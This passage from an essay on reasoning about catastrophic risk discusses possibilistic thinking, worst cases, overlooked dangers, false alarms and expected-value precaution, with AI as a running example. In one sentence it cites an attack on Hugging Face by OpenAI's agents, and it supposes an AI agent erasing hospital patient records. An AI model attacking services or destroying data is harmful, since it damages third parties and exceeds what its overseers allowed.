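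Lazar cites the response to discriminatory algorithms as evidence that anticipating harm can help prevent it. Researchers demonstrated that programs that learn from data could treat disadvantaged minorities unfairly when companies and governments used them to make decisions. They also proposed remedies and campaigned against systems that nobody could fix. The harm so far has been less severe than a reader of this research might have feared, and Lazar gives the researchers much of the credit. Like other claims that a warning changed the outcome, this one needs a comparison with places where nobody acted on the research, which he does not give. Slow adoption or undetected discrimination could also explain why the harm seems less severe.

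His most debatable claim is that AI probably lies within the horizon even if it changes every sector of society. He argues that today's leading companies will probably build it with similar methods, and that society is fairly stable on a large scale. But such AI would change the institutions that his method holds fixed. He accepts that this makes the analysis harder, and that people who expect a very different world or technology should reject it.

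### Worst cases and probabilities

The sociologist Lee Clarke thinks that people pay too little attention to the worst that could happen. In *Worst Cases*, Clarke (2005) contrasts the usual question of how likely a disaster is with asking what its consequences would be, for example if terrorists seized several airliners. He calls the second approach possibilistic thinking. In an interview about the book, he says that an airline crash is extremely unlikely, but that it can still be sensible to consider the consequences of one. His later article *Possibilistic thinking* argues that large disasters don't provide a meaningful distribution from which to calculate probabilities. He wants possibilistic thinking to complement estimates of likelihood, not replace them.

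In *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment*, the sociologist Frank Furedi says he believes that possibilistic thinking has already begun to replace estimates of probability. He blames a loss of confidence in people's ability to know and control the future. He cites a panel that told the US Congress in late 2008 that a biological terrorist attack on the country was likely by 2013. Bob Graham, a former senator, said such an attack could kill ten or a hundred times as many people as the attacks of 11 September 2001. No such attack occurred, although someone sent letters containing ricin to American politicians in 2013. But the panel's forecast is a poor example of possibilistic thinking, because "likely by 2013" is a statement of probability.

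Furedi also criticises the panic about the millennium bug, when people feared that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because many stored years as two digits. There were few serious failures, but this does not prove him right, because programmers had spent years repairing the fault. However, countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures, so some of the spending was probably unnecessary. Comparing countries in this way can help to show whether people prevented a danger or exaggerated it.

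In *Worst-Case Thinking*, the computer security expert Bruce Schneier (2010) objects to imagining the worst outcome and then acting as if it were certain. He says this considers only half of the costs and benefits, and wrongly requires people who propose an action to prove that disaster is impossible. It can also support any position. For example, a nuclear power station could melt down, but without it a country could run short of power and collapse into anarchy. Hansson's test of alternative causes deals with this example, because a disaster is possible whether or not anyone builds the station. Schneier also complains that worst-case thinking rewards ignorance, since people can fill any gap in their knowledge with something frightening.

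These objections don't refute Clarke, who does not recommend treating the worst case as certain. He and Schneier differ more over what to do when nobody can estimate a probability. Schneier regrets that society has stopped calculating risks, but an invented probability is no better than admitting ignorance. One solution is to use the worst case to find precautions and then judge them by their cost. Suppose a hospital asks what would happen if an AI agent erased its patient records. That worst case would not justify giving up computers, but it may lead the hospital to keep a copy offline. The copy costs little and also protects against fires and ordinary mistakes, so it is worth having even if nobody knows how likely the agent is to fail.

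### Dangers that people overlook

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can predict the effects of a change as radical as AI, and that human extinction is only one of many distant possibilities. He concluded that we should go ahead with AI. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, accused him of the "safe uncertainty fallacy", the inference that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will turn out fine. If astronomers saw a huge alien spaceship approaching the Earth, nobody would know what it would do, but that uncertainty would not be a reason to feel safe. Cowen also had reasons for going ahead that don't depend on the fallacy, including the danger that China would develop AI first.

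Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of a disaster is either 0.1 or 10 per cent and finds both figures equally believable. The overall probability is the average, 5.05 per cent. Not knowing which figure is right doesn't justify lowering the estimate to 0.1 per cent or raising it to 50 per cent. The forecaster also can't give extinction a 1 per cent chance just because it is one of a hundred outcomes on a list, unless all hundred are equally likely.

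A company makes the same mistake when it treats a model's failure in a few tests as proof that the model lacks a dangerous ability. The "cannot rule out" declarations avoid this, whatever their other faults.

People can also overlook a danger because nobody has thought of it. Around 1930 chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators because the existing coolants were poisonous or flammable. CFCs were neither, so they passed the obvious safety tests. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland did not warn until 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Asking Hansson's questions about seriousness might have raised concern earlier, because CFCs were new, lasted for decades and spread throughout the atmosphere, a complex system. The questions could not have revealed how the damage would occur, but they could have given scientists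 a reason to monitor where the chemicals went.

AI already has a comparable case in the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, since lists of malicious uses excluded such incidents by design. A forecaster can make some allowance for harms missing from a list. If earlier lists contained two thirds of the serious harms that later occurred, and the dangers on a new list add up to 4 expected incidents a year, a better total estimate is 6. Builders also keep reserves for surprises, and can base the size on how far earlier projects went over budget. Furedi sees a sign of helplessness in a risk manager who recommended a 10 per cent reserve for "unknown unknowns" without knowing how anyone would use it. A record like the builders' can justify such a reserve, but without one the figure is arbitrary, and Schneier's complaint about rewarding ignorance applies.

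A failed forecast can also make people dismiss a real danger. In 1976 American officials feared that a new swine flu would be as deadly as the pandemic of 1918. They vaccinated more than 40 million people, but the disease did not spread. The swine flu pandemic of 2009 was milder than many had feared. Neither case showed that the next new virus would be mild, and Covid-19 later killed millions.

A false alarm is often better evidence about the person who raised it than about the danger. If a critic warns about every new AI model, her false alarms are a reason to ignore her next warning, but not a reason to think the next model is safe. They do count against the new warning if it relies on the same mistaken premise. In AI, however, an earlier warning may have been a false alarm only because the model was too weak, as OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 probably was.

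### Precaution without inevitability

A precaution can be justified even if the disaster it guards against will probably not happen. A 1 per cent chance of a million deaths is an expected loss of 10,000 deaths, so a safeguard that halves the chance prevents 5,000 deaths on average. If a government is willing to spend $10 million to prevent one death, which is somewhat less than the figure American regulators use, the safeguard is worth spending up to $50 billion on.

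Calling a disaster inevitable can weaken the case for safeguards, because it implies that they can only delay the disaster or limit the damage. People who make this claim usually mean that the disaster will happen unless someone acts, so they still need to estimate how much acting would reduce the risk. They also make it easy for critics to dismiss them if the disaster doesn't happen.

The calculation is only as accurate as its probabilities. Suppose experts can say only that the chance of a million deaths is somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 20. The expected loss is then between 10 and 50,000 deaths, and a safeguard that halves the risk is worth between $50 million and $250 billion. That range is enough to justify a safeguard that costs $20 million and to reject one that costs $400 billion. If the safeguard costs between $50 million and $250 billion, the decision depends on a guess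 about the probability.

Multiplying very small, invented probabilities by enormous losses brings back the problem of unlimited arguments. Someone could claim that installing a software update has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing all 8 billion people. The expected loss is eight deaths, so at $10 million per life, avoiding the update would seem to be worth $80 million. But someone else could make the same claim about *not* installing it. Nobody can measure either probability, so neither calculation is evidence of a real risk, and the two arguments cancel out under Hansson's test of alternative causes.

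Precautions can also cause deaths. Suppose the safeguard that prevents 5,000 deaths on average also delays an AI system by a year, and that there is a 20 per cent chance the system would have led to a medicine that saves 40,000 lives a year. The delay then causes 8,000 deaths on average, more than the safeguard prevents. These figures are invented, but anyone who counts the expected deaths from a danger also has to count those from the precaution.

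Some precautions outlast the reason for them. In July 1974 biologists suspended certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. They resumed the work with safeguards after concluding at a conference the following February that the dangers were manageable. Hansson says that massive evidence has since confirmed this decision, but that some activists still describe genetic modification as largely unknown and potentially disastrous. Lifetime bans on blood donation by men who have sex with men are another example. Countries introduced them in the early 1980s to prevent the spread of HIV. Better blood tests later made them unnecessary, but many countries still had them in 2020.

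European Union guidance on the precautionary principle is meant to prevent this. Under the guidance, the principle applies only to plausible risks, and officials should review each measure as new evidence appears.
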